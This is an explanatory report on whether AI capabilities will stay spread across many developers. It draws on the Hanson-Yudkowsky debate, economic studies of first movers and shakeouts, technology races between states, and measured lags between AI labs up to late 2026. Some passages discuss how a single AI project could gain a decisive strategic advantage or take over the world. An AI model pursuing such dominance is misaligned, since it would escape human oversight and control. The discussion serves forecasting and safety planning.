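# Forecasting whether AI capabilities will stay distributed across many developers

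## What is being forecast

AI capabilities are distributed when several independent developers can build systems of roughly equal ability, and concentrated when one developer, or a very few, can build systems that the rest cannot match. The distributed state is also called *multipolar* and the concentrated state *unipolar*, terms from international relations, where a pole is a great power. The forecast is about whether the current leading developers will stay close together or a developer will pull ahead.

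Whether AI capabilities stay distributed matters to governments, because it affects how many organisations a rule or treaty would have to bind. It also matters to companies deciding whether to train their own models or depend on a supplier that may soon have no rivals. People who plan for the safety of advanced AI need the forecast too, because a precaution taken by the leading developer alone stops covering all of the most capable systems once others can build them.

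### Whom to count and what to measure

The number of leading developers depends on what one counts. The usual unit is the company, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic count as three. Counting countries gives a smaller number, because many of the companies share a government. An official worried about a rival state may care mainly about this number. Counting everyone who can run an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives a far larger number, because millions of people could have the same capability. This count shows how many people can use AI but little about how many can advance it, because hardly any of them could train the next model.

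The forecast also requires a measure of how close developers are to each other. The *frontier* is the highest capability that any developer's model has shown by a given date. The *public frontier* counts only released models. A follower's *lag* is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, also called the leader's time lead. The *score gap* is the difference between two models' scores on the same test on the same date.

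The score gap between two developers can change even when the time lag between them doesn't. Suppose that the frontier score on a test rises by 2 points a month and that a follower trails by three months. The score gap is then 6 points. If progress speeds up to 4 points a month and the follower still trails by three months, the gap grows to 12 points. It would be accurate to say that the leader is pulling away, judging by scores, or that nothing has changed, judging by lag. Scores also have a maximum, so once every developer scores close to 100 per cent, the score gap almost disappears, however much the models differ in capability.

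A lead can also consist of research ideas that a developer has kept secret. This kind of lead is the hardest to observe, because a developer may have found a better training method but not yet built a model with it that anyone could test. The lead could also end quickly if an employee takes the method to a competitor. Unreleased models are also hard to observe, though less so, since outsiders have to guess how far ahead of the public models they are.

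Developers are *comparably capable* when they are within a stated lag of the frontier. A state is multipolar if several independent developers are comparably capable, and unipolar if a single developer is ahead of all others by more than the stated lag and stays ahead. The choice of lag can determine whether a state counts as multipolar or unipolar. The six developers below are invented, and the frontier score on their test has been rising by 2 points a month.

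| Developer | Country | Score today | Lag | Within 1 month? | Within 3 months? | Within 9 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 60 | none | yes | yes | yes |
| B | X | 56 | 2 months | no | yes | yes |
| C | X | 54 | 3 months | no | yes | yes |
| D | Y | 50 | 5 months | no | no | yes |
| E | X | 46 | 7 months | no | no | yes |
| F | Y | 44 | 8 months | no | no | yes |
| **Comparably capable** | | | | **1** | **3** | **6** |

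The same set of models gives one leading developer if the allowed lag behind the frontier is one month, three at three months, four at six months and six at nine months. This report uses six months where a source does not set its own lag. All the leaders are in country X until the lag reaches five months, when D adds country Y. If D then publishes its model with open weights, anyone with enough hardware is five months behind the frontier. At a six-month lag, the number of capable users would then have no useful upper limit, but there would still be four capable developers.

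The table shows a single day, but whether a field is unipolar also depends on what happens afterward. Someone who calls this field unipolar at a lag of one month is also predicting that B will not catch up next quarter. The word "several" is ambiguous too, because two leaders may or may not be enough to count as multipolar. A forecast that can turn out right or wrong has to specify all of these things, as in this example: "On 31 December 2028, at least three companies will each have released a model within six months of the public frontier on test T." The rules for deciding whether such a statement came true are its *resolution criteria*, which forecasters write down in advance.

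### Base rates and mechanisms

Suppose a second café opens on a street that already has one, and somebody asks whether it will still be there in two years. One way to answer is to look at other cafés. If twenty opened in the town over the past decade and eight lasted two years, the *base rate* of survival, meaning the share of past cases in which the outcome occurred, is 40 per cent. The twenty cafés are the *reference class*, the cases the forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to learn from. The base rate depends on which cases are chosen. Suppose only five of the twenty opened beside an existing café, and one of those lasted. This narrower class fits the new café better and gives a base rate of 20 per cent, but it rests on much less evidence.

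The other way is to look at this particular café. Rent closed most of the others, but this owner inherited the building and pays none. That is a *mechanistic argument*, one based on the causes at work in the case itself. Judging a case from its reference class is called taking the *outside view*, and judging it from its own details is called taking the *inside view*. Both can go wrong. The record of twenty cafés is a poor guide if a railway station is about to open at the end of the street, and people who know a café owner well tend to believe that this café will be different.

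For AI, the outside view means asking how far ahead the leaders in other technologies and industries got, and how long they stayed ahead. The mechanistic arguments concern factors like the cost of training a model, how easily ideas leak, and *research feedback*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

### The 2008 debate

The question in roughly its present form dates to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected research feedback to carry a single system far beyond all others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, opens with his own summary that there would be "a fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours and "local"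 meant that the gains would stay with one project. Hanson expected many developers to advance together and trade with one another as firms do, although he thought that software copies of human brains would probably arrive before hand-written AI.

Hanson argued largely from cases. The closest example he knew of a group improving its own tools in order to improve them faster was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone how much computers could help the people who develop them, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson attributed this to most tools needing thousands of small insights to work well, which usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

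Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry is ahead of the next. The gap is wider when competitors have unequal resources or when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower when information leaks or standards are shared, because rivals can copy more easily. With more competitors, the best exceeds the second best by less but the average by more, so a crowded field could be close at the top and still leave most developers far behind. On Hanson's reading of history, the earliest life seems to have wiped out every rival form, while farming and industry spread with far less inequality between competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

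Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added some of his own, most importantly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He argued for locality on the grounds that AI programs of different designs then shared almost nothing of what they had learned. A programmer could obtain a database of chess games but could not buy ready-made understanding to plug into a new system. Improvements to one system's code would also be hard to transfer to a system of a different design, so the further gains that built on each improvement would stay with the project that made it. This argument holds only if designs remain that different. Developers who work from a common design, as most makers of large language models now do, can copy one another much more easily.

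By the end, Hanson thought that the main disagreement was about locality, and that it depended on how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture, the deep design that is hard to change piece by piece, and how much comes from content that developers can accumulate and share. He argued that if content matters most and developers keep to common standards, the whole sector could grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project getting far ahead. For the opposite case, he supposed that twenty deep insights in a row each doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and he considered even that nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insight.

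Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about evidence. Yudkowsky granted that the outside view works better on problems from "a barrel of causally similar problems", where people are very optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. For something truly new, he thought it broke down into arguments over which past cases count as similar. In those cases he preferred what he called the weak inside view, which means tracing the causes and accepting only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support is much stronger on one side. Hanson objected that new theories are far too easy to produce, and that a theory should succeed on familiar cases before anyone relies on it for the distant future. Yudkowsky answered that more than one theory often fits the familiar cases.

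The distinction between base rates and mechanisms does not cleanly separate Hanson from Yudkowsky. Hanson's list of factors is a list of mechanisms, and Yudkowsky leaned heavily on the history of how brains evolved. Hanson was also unsure of his trend line, giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that the historical series of growth speed-ups he relied on, from animal brains to industry, would not continue roughly as it had.

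Hanson gave a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-written AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10 per cent. That event is much more extreme than one company being more than six months ahead of the others. Over a decade of ordinary progress, a developer could build up a one-year lead without contradicting Hanson's estimate. Yudkowsky did not insist that the AI's rise take only weeks, since a two-year rise would serve his argument equally well. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after the first of those years, the world might have a year to destroy it.

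### What a lead is worth

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project would get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He called this position a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In the past technology races Bostrom looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead, and he argued that the value of such a lead depends on how fast capability is rising. For example, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

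No lead, however many months long, is a decisive advantage by itself. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's summary, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader posting as diegocaleiro objected that a project need not outproduce everybody, because controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest share of world output. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with taking other people's. Separately, Grace argues that the copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity without giving anybody a decisive advantage, if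 different parties controlled the copies.

Market share is a different measure from capability. A company can have most of the customers even if its model is several months behind the frontier, because the model is cheap or comes with software that people already use. Two factors on Hanson's list concern this gap between quality and sales. Demand may respond only weakly to quality, and users may prefer the product everyone else uses, however good it is. Conversely, a developer that gives its model away could match the leader's capabilities and have no sales.

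None of this provided a way to find out how large leads usually are. On 26 January 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, held a workshop on multipolar scenarios. About two weeks later, Grace (2015), in *Multipolar research questions*, announced that a list of projects from the workshop was online. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* starts from the supposition that AI software is similar to other software. It includes questions about how far ahead of its competitors the leading team tends to be, how often the lead changes, whether a lead in one subsystem produces a lead overall, and how likely a large company such as Google is to be the front-runner in a random new area. It also includes proposals to collect past records of the "lumpiness" of AI progress, since big jumps give single projects a chance to pull far ahead, and to run prediction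 markets on near-term questions that could inform long-run expectations.

The supposition about software is a choice of reference class, and AI Impacts listed alternatives. If armed forces do most of the AI development, the relevant record is that of military projects, and the list has similar entries for industry and universities. A table for a single day cannot show how often the lead changes hands. If developer A is four months ahead in spring and developer B is four months ahead in autumn, a count of developers within three months of the leader, including the leader, will find only one on either date. A forecaster who looked only once might call the field unipolar, although neither developer stayed ahead for a year.

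## Historical base rates for technological leads

The questions that AI Impacts listed in 2015, such as how far ahead the leading team tends to be, are hard to answer from the history of technology. Economists have mostly measured what they can find in old trade directories and newspapers: when a second firm started selling a product, which firm sold the most, and how many firms there were. They have found that rivals usually copy a new technology within a few years, which suggests that AI capabilities will stay distributed. But they have also found that most firms that enter a new industry later leave it, which suggests that few AI developers will remain.

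### How soon rivals arrive

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long competitors took to enter the market after the first commercial sale of each of 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute the decline largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and also to the growth of markets.

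The dates of the study may explain part of the fall. A product launched in 1980 could not have shown a 33-year wait by 2001, so the recent figure may leave out some slow cases. A list of major innovations probably also leaves out many products that nobody thought worth copying. These problems seem unlikely to explain a tenfold drop. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery's review of research on early entry, also cites Vakratsas and colleagues (2003), who found followers entering faster in newer product categories.

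The time to entry can be shorter than the lag defined earlier, because a rival may enter with an inferior copy and take longer to catch up. It can also be longer, because a rival may have been able to build the product for years but waited until there were enough customers. Even if the two were equal, 3.4 years is fast only for industrial products. An AI developer whose rivals needed 3.4 years to match it would be well over six months ahead for almost all of that time.

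Rivals often learn about a new technology before it reaches the market. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly industrial technology leaks. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months of the decision, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year of its appearance. If development takes three years, rivals hear of the project by the halfway point and have at least 18 months to respond before anything is on sale.

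Firms can learn how a rival's product works before they are able to make it themselves. Lieberman and Montgomery report Mansfield's 1981 finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of what it had cost the pioneer. Rivals had duplicated 60 per cent of the patented innovations within four years of their introduction. Mansfield also found that information about production processes leaked more slowly than information about products, although the details of both were usually out within a year.

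Delays measured by citations are longer. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan found that the most frequent citation lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures can be consistent with Mansfield's, because engineers may understand a rival's product long before they publish anything that builds on it. For AI, Mansfield's figures are closer to how long a training method would stay secret, and the citation lags are closer to how long other developers would take to produce new work from it.

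### Whether the first firm stays ahead

Much of the evidence that pioneers keep their lead came from surveys of existing companies. In PIMS, a widely used business database, pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent, and almost half of them led their markets. But the surveys left out pioneers that had gone out of business. Firms also classified themselves, and 52 per cent of those in the database said they were pioneers, including direct competitors in the same product category.

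To avoid both problems, Golder and Tellis (*Pioneer Advantage*, 1993) searched for articles and books written while each market was young. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and give full results for 36. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product. By their count, 17 of the 36 pioneers (47 per cent) had failed, and four (11 per cent) still led their markets. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent. In categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for only five years.

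Golder and Tellis also estimated how much survivorship bias had inflated the earlier results. When they left out the failed pioneers, the average share rose from 10 to 19 per cent, closing about half of the gap to the 30 per cent earlier researchers had found. They suspected that most of the rest of the gap came from surveys that misclassified later, successful firms as pioneers.

Firms that led during a market's early growth did much better than pioneers. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. Only 8 per cent of these early leaders failed, and 53 per cent still led when Golder and Tellis collected their data. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' willingness to commit large resources. Part of the difference follows from the definitions, though, because a firm had to win the early market to count as an early leader but not to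 count as a pioneer.

The base rate for AI therefore depends heavily on whether the current leaders resemble pioneers or the firms that won the growth phase. Each would have roughly a one in ten chance of leading its market decades from now in the first case, and about a one in two chance in the second. It is hard to tell which case applies while a market is still growing, because nobody yet knows which firms historians will call early leaders.

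Golder and Tellis checked whether their choice of categories had made pioneers look weak. In 17 fairly recent consumer categories, one pioneer still led. Another 12 categories came from a magazine's list of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923, 19 of which were still first in 1983, but only one of the 12 leaders had been the pioneer. In seven categories chosen for their famous pioneers, two pioneers still led. The last two samples favour pioneers, so a random sample would probably have given a figure below the 11 per cent found across all 36 categories.

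Category boundaries are harder to defend. Golder and Tellis treat 3M's Thermofax of 1950 as the first copying machine and Xerox, which entered in 1959, as a latecomer. Lieberman and Montgomery object that the right market is plain-paper copying, which Xerox pioneered. Accepting their objection would raise the number of pioneers still in the lead from four to five out of 36. The same problem arises in AI, where a company could be late to chatbots but early to software agents.

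Other research is more favorable to pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery conclude that early entrants have larger market shares on average, though this advantage slowly declines, and that the evidence on profits and survival is mixed. In one analysis of the PIMS data, pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Lieberman and Montgomery also warn that a firm may owe its success mostly to the skills that allowed it to enter first, rather than to entering first.

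None of this measures capability directly. Remington-Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951, and IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955, but these dates don't show whose machines were better. Golder and Tellis come closest when they compare durable goods, such as video recorders, with non-durable goods, such as soap. Pioneers failed in 67 per cent of the durable categories and 28 per cent of the others. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables. By that reasoning, the 67 per cent failure rate is the better guide to AI.

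### How many producers remain

In 1982 Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published a study of 46 new products in which the number of producers typically rose and then fell. Economists call the fall a *shakeout*, and Gort and Klepper dated its start to when exits began to exceed entries for an appreciable period. They argued that early in a market's life, much of the useful knowledge is outside the existing producers, so new firms enter to exploit it. Later, in their account, the producers' own experience matters more, and inefficient firms have to leave.

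A shakeout can happen without a fall in demand. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, note that an industry's output generally keeps rising as firms leave, and that other firms in the industry often buy the ones that exit. A company can therefore disappear from the count of firms while its staff and equipment stay in the industry under another owner.

Later data mostly confirm the pattern. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, followed 33 products up to 1991, including 31 from Gort and Klepper's pool, and found that the number of firms rose and then fell for 25 of the 33. Agarwal and Gort (1996) likewise report that the overwhelming majority of markets go through a phase in which the number of firms falls. The number of firms peaked 11 years after the product's introduction for nuclear reactors and 53 years after for outboard motors,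 and the median was about 25 years for the 26 products with a clear peak. On this record, an industry only a few years old would usually still be gaining firms.

AI may reach its shakeout sooner than that. Jovanovic and Tse found that shakeouts came earlier in industries where technology advanced quickly, which they measured by how fast prices fell. However, their first comparison covers only eight industries, because the original data included price declines up to the shakeout only for those eight.

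Agarwal could not use 15 of the original 46 products, among them DDT and cryogenic tanks, which had gone out of production before the data ended. She also dropped computers and a few others because the trade directory had not listed them consistently. The absence of computers is unfortunate because they are probably the closest analogue to AI in the original study.

The best-known shakeouts are those of American car and tyre makers. The car figures below come from *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper 2001), and the tyre figures come from *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* (Buenstorf and Klepper).

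| | Cars | Tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Peak number of firms | 272 (1909) | 278 (1922) |
| Later counts | 9 (1941) | 122 (1929), 49 (1950) |
| Share of the largest firms | over 80% for three firms (after 1930) | 79% for four firms (1931) |

The firm counts exaggerate how much the top of the tyre industry changed. The same four companies dominated it from the start, with a smaller fifth behind them, so most of the firms that vanished were minor. The car industry did become more concentrated at the top. Ford and General Motors made 38 per cent of American cars in 1911 and over 60 per cent by the 1920s.

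Tyre makers already differed in capability before the shakeout. In 1917 there were 157 of them, but only ten made the cord tyre, a more durable design that then had a tenth of the market. By 1925 nearly every tyre sold was a cord tyre. A count of all tyre makers in 1917 would therefore have greatly overstated how many could make the best product.

Klepper's model of the car industry explains how the number of firms can fall even when they copy each other's innovations quickly. A firm's average cost in any period is *c* − *a*·*g*(*r*) + *e*, where *c* is a cost common to all firms, *r* is the firm's research spending, *a* is how productive its research is, and *e* is an extra cost from bad luck or bad management. The function *g* rises with research spending, but by less and less. In the next period, every firm copies the best improvement at no cost, so *c* falls by the largest *a*·*g*(*r*)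 that any firm achieved.

The model still produces a shakeout, because the same improvement is worth more to a larger firm. Saving $10 on each car is worth $10 million a year to a company that makes a million cars and $10,000 to one that makes a thousand. Larger firms therefore do more research, earn more on each car and expand. The price falls until new firms stop entering, and then the smaller firms with less productive research start to leave. Firms that entered early have had longer to grow, so they are more likely to survive.

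A forecaster can use the speed of imitation to estimate how far the surviving developers will be behind the leader, and the record of shakeouts to estimate how many developers will survive. An industry could lose nine-tenths of its producers and still be multipolar if the remaining ones stayed close in capability.

Economists disagree about what caused the tyre shakeout. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, attribute it to the Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916 that raised the most efficient scale of production. Buenstorf and Klepper emphasise the cord tyre, which drew in new firms but also strengthened the leading producers, who did more research. A third theory is that many firms entered together and a large share learned at about the same time that they were unfit for the business. The cause affects how well the case applies to AI. If a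 single machine was responsible, a forecaster would have to expect a similar invention in AI for the case to apply, whereas returns to research that grow with a firm's size could exist in any industry.

In his lecture slides *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?*, Klepper calls the famous cases of cars, tyres, penicillin and television "extreme cases" and names lasers as the exception. Buenstorf and Klepper report that the number of American laser makers rose for 35 years and then halved in about ten. The four extreme cases all ended with a handful of large firms, and Klepper presents them as examples of that outcome, so they can't show how often a shakeout leaves a single firm in control.

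### Leading-edge chip manufacturing

Advanced chipmaking consolidated more recently, and outsiders can compare chipmakers' capabilities fairly directly by how small and fast their transistors are. At the start of the 2000s, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that run programs. By 2020, only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States could, largely because each new generation of factories cost much more than the last.

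Most of the others stayed in business. GlobalFoundries, for example, stopped work on its next generation of chips in 2018 and kept making older kinds. A count of chip makers would still include it, even though it had left the frontier. Klepper's method would also miss such a case, because he records an exit only when a firm stops making the product altogether.

The lead in chipmaking passed from Intel to TSMC while the number of leading companies was shrinking. Intel began selling processors with a new three-dimensional transistor in 2012, about three years before TSMC and Samsung had chips with similar transistors on the market. TSMC had overtaken Intel by 2018, when it started volume production of a chip generation that Intel was struggling to match. If only companies within six months of the most advanced one are counted as leaders, the industry had a single leader for much of this period,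 Intel at the start and TSMC at the end.

In memory chips, Samsung kept its lead for longer. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how it was first into successive generations of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. At the start of each generation it had a dominant share and little price competition, and it used the high profits from that period to develop the next. They also cite Adner and Kapoor (2010) on makers of lithography tools, which print the patterns on chips. Toolmakers that were first into a new generation did badly when other companies' masks and light-sensitive coatings weren't ready.

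People often cite chip manufacturing in discussions of AI because it is so concentrated. It shows that the front-runner can be overtaken even in an industry with few leaders, but one industry can't show how often that happens.

### Races between states

States can spend far more on a technology than its sales would justify, and they may keep it secret or steal it. Bostrom looked at technology races that included the fission bomb, the fusion bomb and satellites.

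| Technology | First | Second | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

The fusion bomb has two intervals because the length of the lead depends on what counts as matching the leader. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 drew only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955. The American device of 1952 was not a usable weapon because it was too big for any aircraft to carry.

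The longest interval in the table was shorter than some American officials had expected. They thought the Soviet Union might need ten or even twenty years to build a fission bomb, but Soviet spies had obtained many details of the design during the war. The lead also gave the United States less of a military advantage than its length suggests. As late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 atomic bombs, and it would have had to deliver them with slow bombers that the new jet fighters could catch.

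Three races between the same two countries are a very small sample, and in each race the loser later achieved the same thing. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so since. A table that included only achievements a second country matched would omit the Moon landing and make leads look shorter than they are.

States also differ from firms in how often they leave a race. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa is the only country that has dismantled nuclear weapons it built itself. A country can keep an inferior arsenal for decades without losing customers to a better one, so there has been no similar shakeout. If governments supported AI developers for national security reasons, more developers might survive than the industrial record suggests.

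### Sudden jumps

A developer could also pull ahead through a single large advance. AI Impacts looked for such advances, which it called discontinuities, in 37 technological trends. It measured each one by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By 2020 it had found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

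These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, since many of the trends were included because someone had suggested they contained one. The result also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

The size of a jump is also a poor guide to how long the lead will last. Suppose a score has been rising by one point a year when a developer gains 100 points. AI Impacts would record this as a century of progress, but if a rival copies the method within two years, the lead lasts two years. For example, the fission bomb was a jump worth thousands of years of progress, and the Soviet Union had a copy four years later.

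The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, is another of the ten large jumps. Nobody launched a longer ship for about forty years, because the *Great Eastern* had failed commercially and few shipowners wanted to repeat the experiment. Measured by lag alone, this lead is longer than any in the table of state races.

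## How close AI developers have been since 2023

Leads in AI are easier to measure than those in tyres or bombs, because developers release new models every few weeks and outsiders run the same tests on most of them. Industrial pioneers often led for years, but no AI model since early 2024 has led for much more than three months, though some companies have led for longer. Estimates of how far other developers trail the leader range from a few weeks to most of a year, depending on the test and the method.

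### Calculating a lag

A single test can't measure progress for long, because models soon score close to its maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126, and its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

A developer's lag on a given day is the number of days since any public model first matched or beat the developer's best score so far. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight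 model 29 days later, on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Raschka found that several well-known open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Amazon's Ergo at 175 days. A developer's lag is shortest on release day and grows by a day every day until it releases something better, so an average over all days would be longer.

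A new model from the leader doesn't immediately affect the lag. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 368, which put Kimi 31 points behind the frontier. Kimi's lag still grew by only one day that day, because the date when a developer first reached Kimi's score of 337 had not changed.

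### Which companies have led

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models had led since GPT-4, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

In many of the lead changes, a company's new model overtook one of its own earlier models. The table below therefore tracks the lead in Epoch AI's series by company rather than by model, from June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead, to the newest model in Epoch's data.

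| Company in the lead | From | Until | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
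| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 16 June 2026 or later | 187 or more | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

Twelve models took the lead after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the leading company changed only five times. OpenAI led for 597 of the 726 days, or 82 per cent. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led since GPT-4 came out.

A company can lead for a long time without being far ahead. On 4 February 2026, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 149.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed that score the previous August, so Anthropic was about six months behind. The next day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Anthropic's lag fell from about six months to zero, although OpenAI kept the lead.

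OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 is the only clear case of one company being more than six months ahead of all the others. GPT-4 was released in mid-March 2023, and no rival matched it until the end of February 2024. Under a six-month limit, the field would have counted as unipolar from mid-September 2023 until then, but OpenAI did not keep its lead.

The autumn of 2025 was a borderline case. OpenAI's closest rival was apparently xAI, whose Grok 4 scores 147.1, the same as OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had released o3 on 16 April, so by 17 November xAI was seven months behind. But Epoch recalculates all the scores when it adds tests and models, and in an earlier version of its table Grok 4 was 0.16 points above o3. On those scores, xAI was at most about five months behind, and the field was still multipolar.

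Recalculation can also change who led. The same earlier version, from May 2026, put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, which gave it the lead for two weeks in February and March. The later version puts it at 155.1, just below GPT-5.3 Codex. In June 2026, as ProPakistani reported, Epoch announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but the later version puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

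Epoch also treats any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader. It estimates that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

### How many companies were close

The forecast depends more on how many companies are close to the frontier than on which one leads. The next table applies the look-back method to the later version of Epoch's scores.

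| Company | Model | ECI score | When a model first scored as high | Lag on 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | its own release | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 23 April 2026 | 54 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 18 November 2025 | 210 days |
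| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 18 November 2025 | 210 days |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 18 November 2025 | 210 days |

Three of these companies were within six months of the frontier, and Meta was five days outside that limit. Meta had been less than four months behind when it released Muse Spark in April. Epoch's margin of error for Muse Spark's score, 151 to 162, is too wide to show whether Meta was within the limit in June. Two other prominent models, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were at least ten months behind.

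By December 2026, more developers seemed to be close to the leader, although the evidence comes from different tests. On the Progress Index, Anthropic led, with Moonshot 93 days behind and Amazon 177 days behind. Amazon would have passed the six-month limit within a week if it released nothing better.

OpenAI and Google were also close. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.2. Anthropic's previous model had scored 56.3, and Anthropic passed both rivals only when it released Fable 5.2, which scored 69.9. As of 3 December, OpenAI and Google had been behind Anthropic on this test for 24 days. At least five companies were therefore within six months of the frontier on at least one measure. Part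 of the increase since June could come from the change of tests.

### Open-weight models

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 ECI points (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11) behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

These figures appear to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9), but the measured lag was four months.

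Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. It can therefore count as having caught up even if it is probably slightly worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

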